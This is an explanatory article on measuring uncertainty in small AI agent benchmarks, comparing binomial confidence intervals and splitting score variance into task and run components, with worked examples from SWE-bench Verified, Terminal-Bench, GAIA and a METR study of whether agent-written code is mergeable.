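# Statistical uncertainty and unstable rankings in small agent benchmarks

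## What does a score on a few dozen agent tasks measure?

An AI agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that lets it act over many steps. The scaffold gives the model tools such as a browser or a command line, keeps a record of earlier steps, and lets it retry after an error. An agent benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether an agent has solved each one, and an agent's score is usually the share it solves. AI companies quote these scores when they release a model, and their customers use them to decide what to buy.

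Many of these benchmarks have only 30 to 100 tasks, and agents often get one attempt at each. A lead of a few points can therefore depend on two or three tasks that might have turned out differently on a second attempt. Medical researchers, who often have to judge a treatment on a few dozen patients, have long used statistical methods to distinguish chance differences from real ones. These methods apply fairly well to agents, but anyone using them first has to decide what the score measures.

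### From one attempt to a leaderboard

*Terminal-Bench* (2026) introduced Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (a packaged computer environment that starts the same for every agent), a set of automatic tests, and a reference solution showing one valid approach. The agent reads the instruction and works inside the container, for instance compiling a program or training a model. The tests then check the result.

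SWE-bench, the best-known coding benchmark, works in much the same way. Each task is a real bug report or change request from one of 12 open-source Python projects, and the agent has to write a code change that resolves it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the change is graded by running tests the agent never sees. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, while the rest already pass and should still pass afterward. The task counts as solved only if every test passes.

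AssistantBench, a benchmark of multi-step web errands, can give partial credit on a task, so anyone who wants a pass-or-fail result has to choose a cut-off.

On the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, where every agent attempts every task five times, OpenAI's Codex CLI scaffold running GPT-5.5 scores 83.4%, with a reported margin of ±2.2 points. Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude 5 Fable ranks below it at 83.1% ± 2.0. The same Claude model appears again at 80.4% with a different scaffold, because each row ranks a combination of model and scaffold. By September 2026, Harbor, the platform that distributes the benchmark, listed 22 entries, with the top five between 85.8% and 87.4%. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so the gap between first and fifth place was less than two tasks.

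The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) covers nine benchmarks. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) built it partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Only two of the nine benchmarks already had results for four or more of their models in the same scaffold. Their software runs any agent on any of the nine, logs every call to a model and totals the cost. Their 21,730 runs, each a single attempt at a single task, cost about $40,000.

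### Why the sets are small

Even at less than two dollars an attempt, the cost adds up over many attempts. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tabulates what HAL paid for a full run, meaning one attempt at every task in a benchmark.

| Benchmark | What the agent does | Tasks | Median cost of a full run | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproduces the computations of research papers | 45 | $66 | $510 |
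| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Resolves software issues | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| tau-bench Airline | Handles airline customers' requests | 50 | $22 | $180 |
| SciCode | Implements scientific algorithms | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| GAIA | Answers questions that need web research | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| Online Mind2Web | Carries out tasks on live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| USACO | Solves competitive programming problems | 307 | $56 | $276 |

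AssistantBench, with 33 tasks in HAL, is smaller than any of these, and a full run averaged $120. On the SWE-bench subset, the cost per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and the scaffold. The dollar figures reflect the models and prices of their time, and the GAIA maximum leaves out discounts for repeated text.

SWE-bench Verified Mini contains 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. At the median cost of $3.26 a task, running one agent on all 500 would cost about $1,600, and five runs would cost about $8,000. A single full run with the most expensive model would cost $16,000. Evaluators therefore cut tasks, repeats, or both. Cutting tasks may also change how agents rank. Kapoor and colleagues write that cost forced them to rely on single runs for most of their evaluations, and they left Claude Opus 4.1 off Online Mind2Web after estimating that it would cost $20,000.

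Smaller projects also choose their number of tasks based on cost. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026), which compares programs that choose which model handles a request, used 30, 60, 100 and 100 tasks from four benchmarks. It based those sizes on API prices and did not calculate how many tasks the comparison needed. Cost also helps explain why papers leave out margins of error. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *FLYAOC*, name SWE-bench, GAIA and three other influential agent benchmarks whose papers give scores without intervals or significance tests, and attribute this to the expense of running agents. But expense can't be the only reason. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models in general, many of them far cheaper to run, and found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16%.

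### SWE-bench Verified in 2026

Much of the data on how agent scores vary comes from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI published this subset of SWE-bench in August 2024, after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of the original problems and kept 500. On 23 February 2026, the company announced that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and advised other developers to stop too.

OpenAI gave two reasons. First, its engineers had audited 138 problems that the model o3 failed to solve consistently over 64 attempts, and found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark, not counting any faults in the other 362. Some tests required a function name that the task never mentioned. Second, every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for at least some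 tasks, so those tasks were evidently in the models' training data.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* after auditing that benchmark too and estimating that about 30% of its tasks were broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, dates the reversal to July 2026 and notes that labs still publish scores on these benchmarks, now with footnotes about memorisation. A SWE-bench Verified score is therefore poor evidence of how well a frontier model codes. The benchmark's results can still be used to study how much scores vary by chance, because the arithmetic is the same whether or not the tasks are sound.

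### Two readings of the same number

Suppose agent A solves 30 of 50 tasks, a score of 60%. That score can estimate two different quantities. One is the average share of those 50 tasks that A would solve over many repeated attempts. The other is the average share it would solve of tasks of that kind in general, of which the 50 are a sample. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalized accuracy.

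The second reading needs a wider margin of error because more of the result counts as chance. Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent can solve a task today and fail it tomorrow. This inconsistency is the only source of chance under the first reading, but the second also includes the choice of tasks, since another 50 might have suited the agent better or worse.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, write the two sources down separately. Give each task a probability $\rho$ that the agent solves it on any one attempt. With $M$ tasks and $N$ runs of each, the variance of the score as an estimate for tasks in general is

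$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\text{average of } \rho(1-\rho)}{N}\right)$$

where $\tau^2$ is the variance of $\rho$ from task to task. Leave out $\tau^2$ and the rest is the variance for the first reading.

Suppose A always solves 20 of its 50 tasks, never solves 10 and solves the other 20 half the time. Its average success probability is 60%, the average of $\rho(1-\rho)$ is 0.10, and $\tau^2$ is 0.14. With one run per task, the standard error (the typical distance between the score and the truth) is 4.5 points for a claim about these 50 tasks. For a claim about all tasks of this kind, it is 6.9 points, assuming the 50 tasks have the same mix as the wider set. More runs per task would shrink the first error toward zero, but the second would never fall below 5.3 points, because rerunning the same tasks gives no information about other tasks.

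This distinction affects model comparisons in practice. Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. NIST's *New Report*, which announced their work, notes that some pairs of models may differ clearly on the questions in a benchmark but not on the wider universe of similar questions. It also warns that the usual formula for a standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of questions, suits the wider universe but overstates the uncertainty in performance on the benchmark's own questions.

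The Terminal-Bench leaderboard lists one agent's score as 83.4% ± 2.2. If this is a 95% margin, it can only apply to the first reading. With five runs of each of the 89 tasks, the margin for tasks in general would be about ±3.5 points even in the most favourable case, where all the tasks are equally hard for the agent. In the least favourable case, where the agent either always or never solves a given task, it would be about ±7.7. These wider margins are the relevant ones for a customer who wants to know how the agent will do on other command-line work.

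A claim about "these tasks" also needs to specify the benchmark version, because the tasks change. Terminal-Bench (2026) announced repairs to 28 of the 89 tasks in May 2026. It also removed 8 tasks and repaired 19 for version 4.0. An exact statement about version 2.0 therefore describes a task set that its maintainers have since replaced.

### Tasks that somebody chose

Most people who quote a score mean the second reading. The formula for its margin treats the tasks as independent random draws from a wider population. Milletarì and Kundu call this "a modeling assumption, not a guarantee of benchmark construction", and taken literally, it is false for most benchmarks.

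In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 7% of the benchmarks relied on random sampling alone. Another 12.3% used only convenience samples, meaning data that was easy to get, and a further 27% used them for some items. Many of the rest had items that their designers picked to fit a plan or a rule, which is often sensible but isn't random either. The reviewers mention a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A model's score on that exam would not predict how it handles larger numbers.

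Some agent benchmarks also use tasks that weren't randomly sampled. For FLYAOC, in which agents collect facts about fruit-fly genes from research papers, Zhang and colleagues began with about 17,000 genes. They kept the well-studied genes that had at least 10 full-text papers available and suitable facts to find, then chose the 100 with the most such facts from the remaining 314. Their intervals show how much the results depend on which of those 100 genes one counts. Statistics alone can't justify applying the intervals to an obscure gene with only three papers. In *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing*, two of the four task sets were random samples and the other two were the first 100 tasks on a filtered list, so its conclusions extend only to the tasks in the test.

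*SOTA or Luck?* (2026) points out that SWE-bench tasks from the same software project share a codebase, which can raise or lower every agent's results on them together. Fifty tasks from a handful of projects then provide less information than fifty unrelated ones, and a formula that assumes the tasks are independent gives too narrow a margin of error.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) relaxes some of these conditions. It argues that a random sample from a definite population is enough, and that the inference can still be valid if the models and the test data are somewhat dependent, though this may require a much larger sample. That helps a benchmark whose tasks were sampled from a list, but does little for one whose tasks were chosen by hand.

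An example from Milletarì and Kundu shows how much the mix of tasks can matter. An agent solves harder tasks 20% of the time and easier tasks 80% of the time. If three quarters of real tasks are harder ones, its true success rate is 35%. If a benchmark contains equal numbers of each, perhaps for balance, the agent will score around 50%, and more runs will make that score more precise without bringing it closer to 35%. The wider margin is therefore best read as a minimum, because it accounts for chance in randomly sampling tasks but not for choosing an unrepresentative mix.

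### Four terms, in plain words

A second invented agent, B, attempts the same 50 tasks as A and solves 35, which puts it 10 percentage points ahead. Both agents solve 26 of the tasks and both fail 11. Of the remaining 13, B alone solves 9 and A alone solves 4.

The null hypothesis is the explanation we try to rule out, in this case that the agents are equally good. If it is true, each of the 13 tasks was like a coin toss, with A and B equally likely to be the one that solved it.

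The p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the actual one if the null hypothesis holds. Thirteen tosses of a fair coin split 9 to 4 or more unevenly, in either direction, about 27% of the time, so the p-value is 0.27. Researchers customarily treat a value below 0.05 as evidence against the null hypothesis, and 0.27 is far above that. Equal agents would produce a gap like this fairly often, which is different from saying that there is a 27% chance the agents are equal.

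A confidence interval is a range of plausible values for a quantity, produced by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repetitions, usually 95%. If A's 50 tasks are treated as a random sample, an exact calculation from its 30 successes gives a 95% interval of roughly 45% to 74%. An agent that solves fewer than half of such tasks could have scored 60% by chance, and so could one that solves nearly three quarters.

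Power is the chance that a test detects a real difference. Suppose B truly is 10 points better, and the two agents get different results on about a quarter of tasks, as they did here. A comparison on 50 tasks would then reach a p-value below 0.05 only about one time in five. The rest of the time, an evaluator would find "no significant difference" between agents that do differ, so a large p-value from a small benchmark is weak evidence that two agents are equal.

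### What carries over from small clinical trials

An engineer choosing between two agents on 50 tasks is in much the same position as a company running an early trial of a cancer drug, which may enrol 40 patients and count those whose tumours shrink. Each patient is expensive, the outcome is a yes or a no, and the company has to decide on the next trial without waiting for a thousand more cases. Exact methods for small counts therefore suit both.

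The largest difference from a clinical trial is that an agent can attempt the same task again from an identical starting point, with no memory of the first try. Repeated runs let an evaluator measure the agent's inconsistency directly. Patients can't be reset this way, because taking a drug changes them. Crossover trials, in which patients take both treatments in turn, come closest, but they only make sense for stable conditions and for drugs whose effects wear off. Two agents can also routinely face exactly the same tasks, while a trial usually has to compare two different groups of people.

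The trial has a clearer basis for its p-value, because the researchers decide at random who gets which treatment. Its patients are also a convenience sample, often whoever turned up at the participating hospitals, but the random assignment provides the chance that the null hypothesis describes. An agent comparison has no such assignment, because every agent attempts every task. Its p-value has to rely on the agents' variation between runs if the claim covers only these tasks, or on an imagined random draw of tasks if the claim extends further.

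## How uncertain is a single score?

Agent A solved 30 of 50 tasks, and its exact interval of roughly 45% to 74% assumes that the tasks are independent random draws from a large population and that each is run once. Each draw then has the same unknown probability $p$ of being solved, so the number of solved tasks follows a binomial distribution.

Several formulas convert such a count into an interval. They give nearly the same interval for a score of 60%, but the most popular one gives very inaccurate intervals for scores close to 0% or 100%.

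### Inverting two binomial tests

The exact method is named after C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson, who introduced it in 1934. It tries every possible value of $p$ and keeps the ones that the result doesn't rule out. If A's true rate were 40%, it would solve 30 or more tasks only 0.3% of the time, so 40% is implausibly low. At a true rate of 50% it would do so 10% of the time, so the method keeps 50%. The chance of 30 or more successes rises with $p$ and reaches 2.5% at 45.2%, which is the lower limit. The upper limit is 73.6%, where the chance of 30 or fewer successes has fallen to 2.5%.

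For $x$ successes in $n$ tasks and an allowed error rate $\alpha$ (0.05 for a 95% interval), the limits $p_L$ and $p_U$ solve

$$\sum_{k=x}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}, \qquad \sum_{k=0}^{x}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=\frac{\alpha}{2}$$

with $p_L = 0$ when the agent solves nothing and $p_U = 1$ when it solves everything.

Nobody has to solve these equations by trial and error. Imagine drawing $n$ random numbers between 0 and 1. At least $x$ of them fall below $p$ exactly when the $x$-th smallest does, and the $x$-th smallest follows a beta distribution with parameters $x$ and $n-x+1$. So the limits are quantiles of beta distributions:

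$$p_L = B\!\left(\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, x,\; n-x+1\right), \qquad p_U = B\!\left(1-\tfrac{\alpha}{2};\, x+1,\; n-x\right)$$

Here $B(q; a, b)$ is the value that a beta variable with parameters $a$ and $b$ falls below with probability $q$. Agent A's limits are the 2.5% point of Beta(30, 21) and the 97.5% point of Beta(31, 20). Both can be computed in a spreadsheet.

An interval constructed this way misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, whatever that rate is. It lies entirely above the true rate only when the agent's count is in the top 2.5% of outcomes at that rate, and entirely below only when the count is in the bottom 2.5%.

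### The textbook interval and two alternatives

Most published error bars come from a simpler formula, the Wald interval. It replaces the binomial distribution with a normal curve and uses the observed score $\hat p = x/n$ to estimate the standard error:

$$\hat p \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

with $z = 1.96$ for 95%. For agent A that is 60% ± 13.6 points. AI researchers often call it the CLT interval, after the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal curve for large samples.

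Edwin Wilson's interval, from 1927, also uses the normal curve but tests each candidate $p$ with the standard error that this $p$ would imply. A candidate stays in if it is within $z\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ of the observed score. Squaring that condition gives a quadratic equation in $p$, and its two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{x+z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)+\frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

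The centre of A's interval moves from 60% to 59.3%, as if A had attempted about four extra tasks and solved two of them.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes one's beliefs about $p$ before seeing any results. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common choice for someone with no particular expectation. After $x$ successes in $n$ trials, it becomes Beta($x$ + ½, $n - x$ + ½), and the interval is the middle 95% of that distribution. Anyone who accepts the prior can say there is a 95% probability that the true rate lies in this interval, which they can't say of a confidence interval. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that the Jeffreys interval is always contained in the Clopper–Pearson interval. It nearly matches a variant of Clopper–Pearson that counts only half the probability of the observed result in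 each tail.

| 95% interval | 30 of 50 solved | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson (exact) | 45.2% to 73.6% | 0% to 7.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Wald | 46.4% to 73.6% | 0% to 0% | 100% to 100% |
| Wilson | 46.2% to 72.4% | 0% to 7.1% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Jeffreys | 46.2% to 72.7% | 0% to 4.9% | 95.1% to 100% |

For agent A, the choice of formula moves either end of the interval by little more than a point, so other concerns matter more for a mid-range score.

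### When an agent solves nothing, or everything

If A had solved none of the 50 tasks, its observed score and Wald standard error would both be zero, so the interval would run from 0% to 0%. Taken literally, that interval would mean that 50 failures prove A can never solve a task of this kind. Similarly, a perfect score would give an interval from 100% to 100%. With one, two or three successes out of 50, the Wald interval has some width but extends below 0%.

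These cases aren't rare. An agent with a true rate of 95% solves all 50 tasks about 8% of the time, and the Wald interval then runs from 100% to 100%. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, found zero-width and out-of-range intervals on two real tests. The first has 20 questions in which agents spell out strings using 26 tools, one for each letter, and the second has 15 competition mathematics problems.

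The exact limit is especially simple here. An agent with true rate $p$ fails all $n$ tasks with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the highest rate that the result leaves plausible:

$$p_{\text{max}} = 1-0.05^{1/n}$$

For 50 tasks, the one-sided upper limit is 5.8%. It puts the whole 5% error allowance at the upper end, which makes sense when there is no lower end to estimate. The two-sided interval in the table has a 2.5% allowance at each end, so its upper limit is 7.1%.

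Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the limit is close to $3/n$, a shortcut called the "rule of three". For 50 tasks it gives 6%. The shortcut is always slightly too high, by about two percentage points at 15 tasks and by almost nothing at 100. It can also be used to estimate how many attempts an evaluation needs. To show that an agent does something harmful in fewer than 1% of attempts, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a single harmful one, since with only 50 the upper limit is still nearly 6%.

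The Jeffreys interval also has a weakness at zero successes, where its upper limit of 4.9% is too low. Brown and colleagues propose replacing that limit with the exact two-sided one in this case only. Wilson's upper limit is almost identical to the exact one.

### How often the intervals contain the truth

The binomial distribution gives the probability of every possible count, so we can calculate how often a 95% interval actually contains the true rate. Brown and colleagues did this for a wide range of sample sizes and true rates, and found that how often the Wald interval contains the true rate varies erratically, even where textbooks recommend using it.

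At a true rate of 50%, the Wald interval's coverage is 95.1% with 17 tasks, 90.4% with 18, and still only 91.9% with 40. With 100 tasks, it is 95.2% at a true rate of 10.6% but 91.1% at 10.7%. Coverage jumps like this because counts are whole numbers. Six successes out of 100 give a Wald interval that ends at 10.65%. A true rate of 10.6% is just inside that interval and 10.7% is just outside, so coverage drops by the probability of getting exactly six successes, about 4%. Every method based on whole counts has some jumps, but the Wald interval's coverage is also too low on average.

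Textbooks usually add a condition for using the Wald interval, such as at least five expected successes and five expected failures. Under that condition, the Wald interval's coverage can still fall to 87% in very large samples, while Wilson's stays at about 93.6% or higher. Outside that condition, Wilson's coverage can fall to about 84% when the true rate is extremely close to 0% or 100%. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2002), in *Confidence Intervals for a binomial proportion and asymptotic expansions*, found that the Wald interval is also longer on average than most of its competitors, except when the true rate is near 0% or 100%.

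Bowyer and colleagues repeated the exercise for AI evaluations, this time by simulation. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0% and 100%. For each rate, they generated 200 artificial test results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), and they repeated everything with five random seeds. On 100 questions, the nominal 95% Wald interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and less often on smaller tests. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also fell short of 95%. Wilson's interval and a Bayesian interval with a uniform prior came close to 95% at every size.

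This design somewhat favours the Bayesian method, because the simulated rates came from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. To check for this, Bowyer and colleagues also generated data from other distributions and from fixed rates of 50%, 80% and 95%. The Bayesian intervals became too wide in some of these checks, but they generally did no worse than the Wald interval. Larger benchmarks can also have very small samples when people report scores by category. FrontierMath has around 300 hard mathematics problems in 23 categories, some with fewer than three problems.

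At 100 questions, a shortfall of 2.5 percentage points means that the interval misses 7.5% of the time instead of 5%, which is 50% more often than it should. The better formulas take one line of code, so there is no good reason to accept the shortfall.

### Is the exact interval too wide?

The Clopper–Pearson interval errs in the opposite direction from the Wald interval, containing the true rate more often than intended. With 50 tasks and a true rate of 60%, it contains the true rate 97.1% of the time, compared with 94.1% for each of the other three intervals. Brown and colleagues call the Clopper–Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and recommend Wilson or Jeffreys for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they suggest a simpler version of Wilson's interval, which adds two successes and two failures to the data and then applies the Wald formula. Bowyer and colleagues also prefer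 Wilson or a Bayesian interval.

Several statisticians disagreed in comments published with the 2001 paper. Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta argued that too much coverage is a lesser fault than too little. George Casella wrote, "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" The critics also pointed to refined exact methods that keep the coverage guarantee with shorter intervals. In their comparison on samples of 25, Corcoran and Mehta found such intervals at most 2.5 percentage points longer than the Jeffreys interval. Brown and colleagues replied that this difference can be 8% or 10% of the interval's length, which they didn't consider negligible. They added that most statistical models are only approximately true, so a strict guarantee derived from the model is partly an illusion.

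For agent A, the exact interval is 28.4 points wide and Wilson's is 26.2. A Wilson interval based on 42 tasks would be about as wide as the exact interval based on 50, so using the exact interval for its guarantee loses roughly as much precision as dropping eight tasks. That loss matters when each run costs several dollars, but it is not large.

The objection that the binomial model is only approximate seems stronger for agent benchmarks than for counting defective parts in a factory, because agent tasks are rarely random or independent. But it doesn't clearly favour the shorter interval, since a little extra width is useful when the model's likely errors make an interval too narrow. The exact interval is the safer default for a single headline score and for any claim that rests on a zero or perfect result. Wilson's interval is reasonable where average coverage of about 95% is enough, while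 the only argument for Wald's is that people are used to it.

### When tasks are not identical coins

The binomial model treats every task as equally hard, at least to someone who doesn't know which tasks will come up. Real tasks vary greatly in difficulty, and whether this matters depends on what the score is supposed to estimate.

If agent A again always solves 20 tasks, never solves 10 and solves the other 20 half the time, the binomial variance for a single task is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. This is the sum of 0.10 from A's inconsistency and 0.14 from differences between tasks. The binomial interval is correct for a claim about tasks in general, based on a random sample, because it already accounts for the differences in difficulty.

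If the claim is only about these 50 tasks, the variance should not include the 0.14. A's score can vary only through the 20 uncertain tasks, and it would land between 52% and 68% in about 96% of full runs. A binomial model with the same average would give a range of 46% to 74%. For a fixed set of tasks, the binomial interval therefore overstates the noise between runs, by quite a lot in this example. Repeated runs are needed to find out how the 0.24 divides, because one run of each task can produce the same passes and failures however it divides.

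Related tasks cause the opposite error. Suppose the 50 tasks come from 10 software projects, five from each, and the agent either understands a project and solves all five or doesn't and solves none. Thirty successes out of 50 then amount to six out of 10, for which the exact interval runs from 26% to 88%. Real tasks are less strongly linked than this, so the true uncertainty of a benchmark with shared projects lies somewhere between this interval and the one for 30 out of 50.

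Bowyer and colleagues simulated questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Of the methods they tried on small samples, only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached its stated coverage. The ordinary Wald interval did not, even with a standard correction for groups. In *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) studied agents that operate phone apps. Tasks in the same app share screens and navigation steps, so an agent that struggles with one tends to struggle with others. They report under-coverage rates above 50% on realistic benchmark structures for intervals that ignore this dependence.

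D'Oro and colleagues' own remedy uses Wilson intervals for repeated attempts at a single task setup, and resamples tasks within each app to get an interval for the whole benchmark. They don't resample the apps, because these were hand-picked. The resulting interval therefore applies only to those apps, and a different set could give a score outside it. Exact formulas don't fix this, because they compute binomial probabilities exactly but don't account for where the tasks came from.

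### Fifty tasks drawn from five hundred

Sometimes the wider population is a definite list. An evaluator who can't afford all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified might draw 50 at random and use the result to estimate what the agent would score on the full set. Part of the population is then already in the sample, and the uncertainty should be smaller. The finite-population correction multiplies the standard error by

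$$\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

where $N$ is the size of the full benchmark and $n$ the size of the sample. With 50 of 500 this is 0.95, so the interval narrows by only about 5%. Agent A's Wald margin would shrink from 13.6 points to 12.9. With 250 of 500 the factor is 0.71, and with all 500 it is zero, since nothing remains to estimate.

Sampling a tenth of the benchmark reduces the uncertainty only slightly, because the results on the other 450 tasks are still unknown. The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on the number of tasks sampled, so 50 random tasks give only a slightly more precise estimate for a benchmark of 500 tasks than for one of 50,000.

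The 5% narrowing applies to predicting the result of one full run on all 500 tasks. If the aim is to estimate the agent's average success rate on those tasks over many runs, the correction shrinks only the variance from differences between tasks, and the variance from the agent's inconsistency stays the same. If the full benchmark had the same mix of sure, impossible and uncertain tasks as A's example, the interval for this average would narrow by about 3%. The correction also requires a random draw, so it doesn't apply to a subset picked because the tasks are cheap to run or seem representative.

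### A real zero

METR's *Research Update* (2025) has almost all of these problems in one small dataset. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, wanted to know whether a project's maintainers would accept code that passes automatic tests. It gave 18 real issues from two open-source projects, 15 from one and three from the other, to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Human maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours on each issue. METR scored the agent's code with the maintainers' own tests. It also had people review one randomly chosen run per task for everything else a maintainer would care about, such as documentation and formatting.

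The agent passed the tests 38% of the time, averaged over several runs of each of the 18 tasks, with a 95% margin of ±19 points. With one run per task, the Wald formula would give ±22 points. The actual margin is slightly smaller, as one would expect when averaging over runs removes some of the noise between them. If the agent had run each task once and solved seven, the exact 95% interval would be 17% to 64%.

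Reviewers had time for 15 of the 18 tasks. Four of those 15 runs had passed the tests and 11 had failed. METR gives the pass rate as 27% ± 20, but the exact interval is 8% to 55%, which extends much further above 27% than below it. The fault counts are consistent, since the rates listed for the two groups of runs add up to 57 individual faults. The same total follows from the statement that all 15 runs had at least three kinds of fault, nine had at least four, and three had all five.

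None of the 15 solutions was fit to merge as it stood. METR's first chart showed this result with a confidence interval of [0, 0], which is what the Wald formula gives when there are no successes. The day after publication, METR replaced the chart and noted in its changelog that the interval had been wrong. The exact one-sided 95% upper limit for zero out of 15 is 18%, or 20% by the rule of three, so the result is compatible with an agent that produces mergeable code on almost one task in five.

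METR most wanted to know how often code that passes the tests is also mergeable, and only the four passing runs bear on that. None of the four was mergeable, which puts the upper limit for the true rate at 53%. From the counts alone, about half of all passing solutions could have been mergeable.

The reviewers also recorded the faults they found, which makes the finding more convincing than the counts alone suggest. Each of the four passing solutions had at least three kinds of fault, and METR estimated that each would take at least 15 minutes to repair, and 26 on average, so none was a near miss. But the 18 tasks weren't a random sample. METR worked through suitable issues from the shortest upward, and 15 of them came from a single project with unusually strict standards for tests and documentation. The 18% limit applies at best to work of that kind, and even then it is probably too low,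 because those 15 tasks are so closely related.

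## Do repeated runs make up for too few tasks?

Writing a new benchmark task takes skilled work, while rerunning an agent on an existing one only costs money. Agents on the Terminal-Bench leaderboard attempt each of 89 tasks five times, which gives 445 results per agent. The extra runs help a great deal with claims about those 89 tasks, but much less with claims about command-line work in general, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it attempts the same task.

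### Two parts of the variance

The variance of a score, as an estimate for tasks in general, has a task part and a run part. With $n$ tasks, $K$ runs of each and a probability $p$ that the agent solves a given task on any one attempt, the formula from Milletarì and Kundu becomes

$$\text{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{w}{K}\right), \qquad w = \text{average of } p(1-p)$$

Here $\tau^2$ is the between-task variance of $p$, and $w/K$ is the run noise. More runs shrink only the run noise, while more tasks shrink both parts.

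If $\mu$ is the average of $p$ over all tasks of that kind, $\tau^2 + w$ always equals $\mu(1-\mu)$, the variance of a single pass-or-fail attempt at a random task. The intraclass correlation $r$ is the task part's share of that total, $r = \tau^2/(\tau^2 + w)$. Substituting it gives a more convenient form:

$$\text{Var} = \frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{n}\left(r + \frac{1-r}{K}\right)$$

If the intraclass correlation $r$ is 1, the agent either always or never solves each task, so a second run adds nothing. If $r$ is 0, all tasks are equally hard for the agent, and a second run of an old task is as informative as a run of a new one. Agent A always solves 20 tasks, never solves 10 and is uncertain on 20, so its $r$ is 0.14/0.24, or 0.58.

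Suppose an agent passes 60% of 89 tasks, with an intraclass correlation of 0.65. The table gives the standard error of its score, in percentage points, under each reading.

| Design | For tasks in general | For the tasks in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 89 tasks, one run each | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 89 tasks, five runs each | 4.4 | 1.4 |
| 89 tasks, unlimited runs | 4.2 | 0 |
| 445 tasks, one run each | 2.3 | 1.4 |

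Going from one run per task to five adds 356 attempts but reduces the error in estimating performance on tasks in general by only 0.8 points. Running 124 tasks once each would give the same precision.

A common mistake is to treat the 445 results as independent, which gives a standard error of 2.3 points and a 95% margin of ±4.6. That would be right for 445 different tasks, but these results come from five runs of each of 89 tasks. The correct margin for the agent's score on tasks in general is ±8.6 points. For its score on these 89 tasks alone, ±4.6 is too wide. Milletarì and Kundu show how pooling understates the uncertainty about tasks in general, using simulated results from 20 runs of each of 20 tasks. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, while pooling all 400 results gave 2.5. When they continued to 100 runs per task, the pooled standard error kept shrinking although the agent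 had still attempted only 20 tasks.

### How large is the intraclass correlation?

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it by running agents 64 times on each question. They used all 165 validation questions of GAIA and a random 50 of the 824 questions in FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents. On FRAMES, the intraclass correlation of eight models ranged from 0.50 to 0.74. On GAIA they reported it separately for three difficulty levels, with web search switched on:

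| GAIA level | GPT-4o: solved | GPT-4o: intraclass correlation | GPT-5: solved | GPT-5: intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 22.7% | 0.56 | 62.3% | 0.77 |
| 2 | 23.2% | 0.66 | 54.2% | 0.75 |
| 3 (hardest) | 6.6% | 0.30 | 44.2% | 0.63 |

Mustahsan and colleagues read a low intraclass correlation as a sign of an inconsistent agent, and recommend trusting a gain in accuracy only if the correlation rises too. But on the hardest level, the variances they report imply that $w$ was about 0.04 for GPT-4o and 0.09 for GPT-5, so GPT-5's results varied more from run to run even though its intraclass correlation was twice as high. GPT-4o failed nearly every question, so its questions differed little in difficulty, and its small run-to-run variance made up a large share of the total variance. The intraclass correlation is useful for planning how many runs to do, but it doesn't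 measure consistency on its own.

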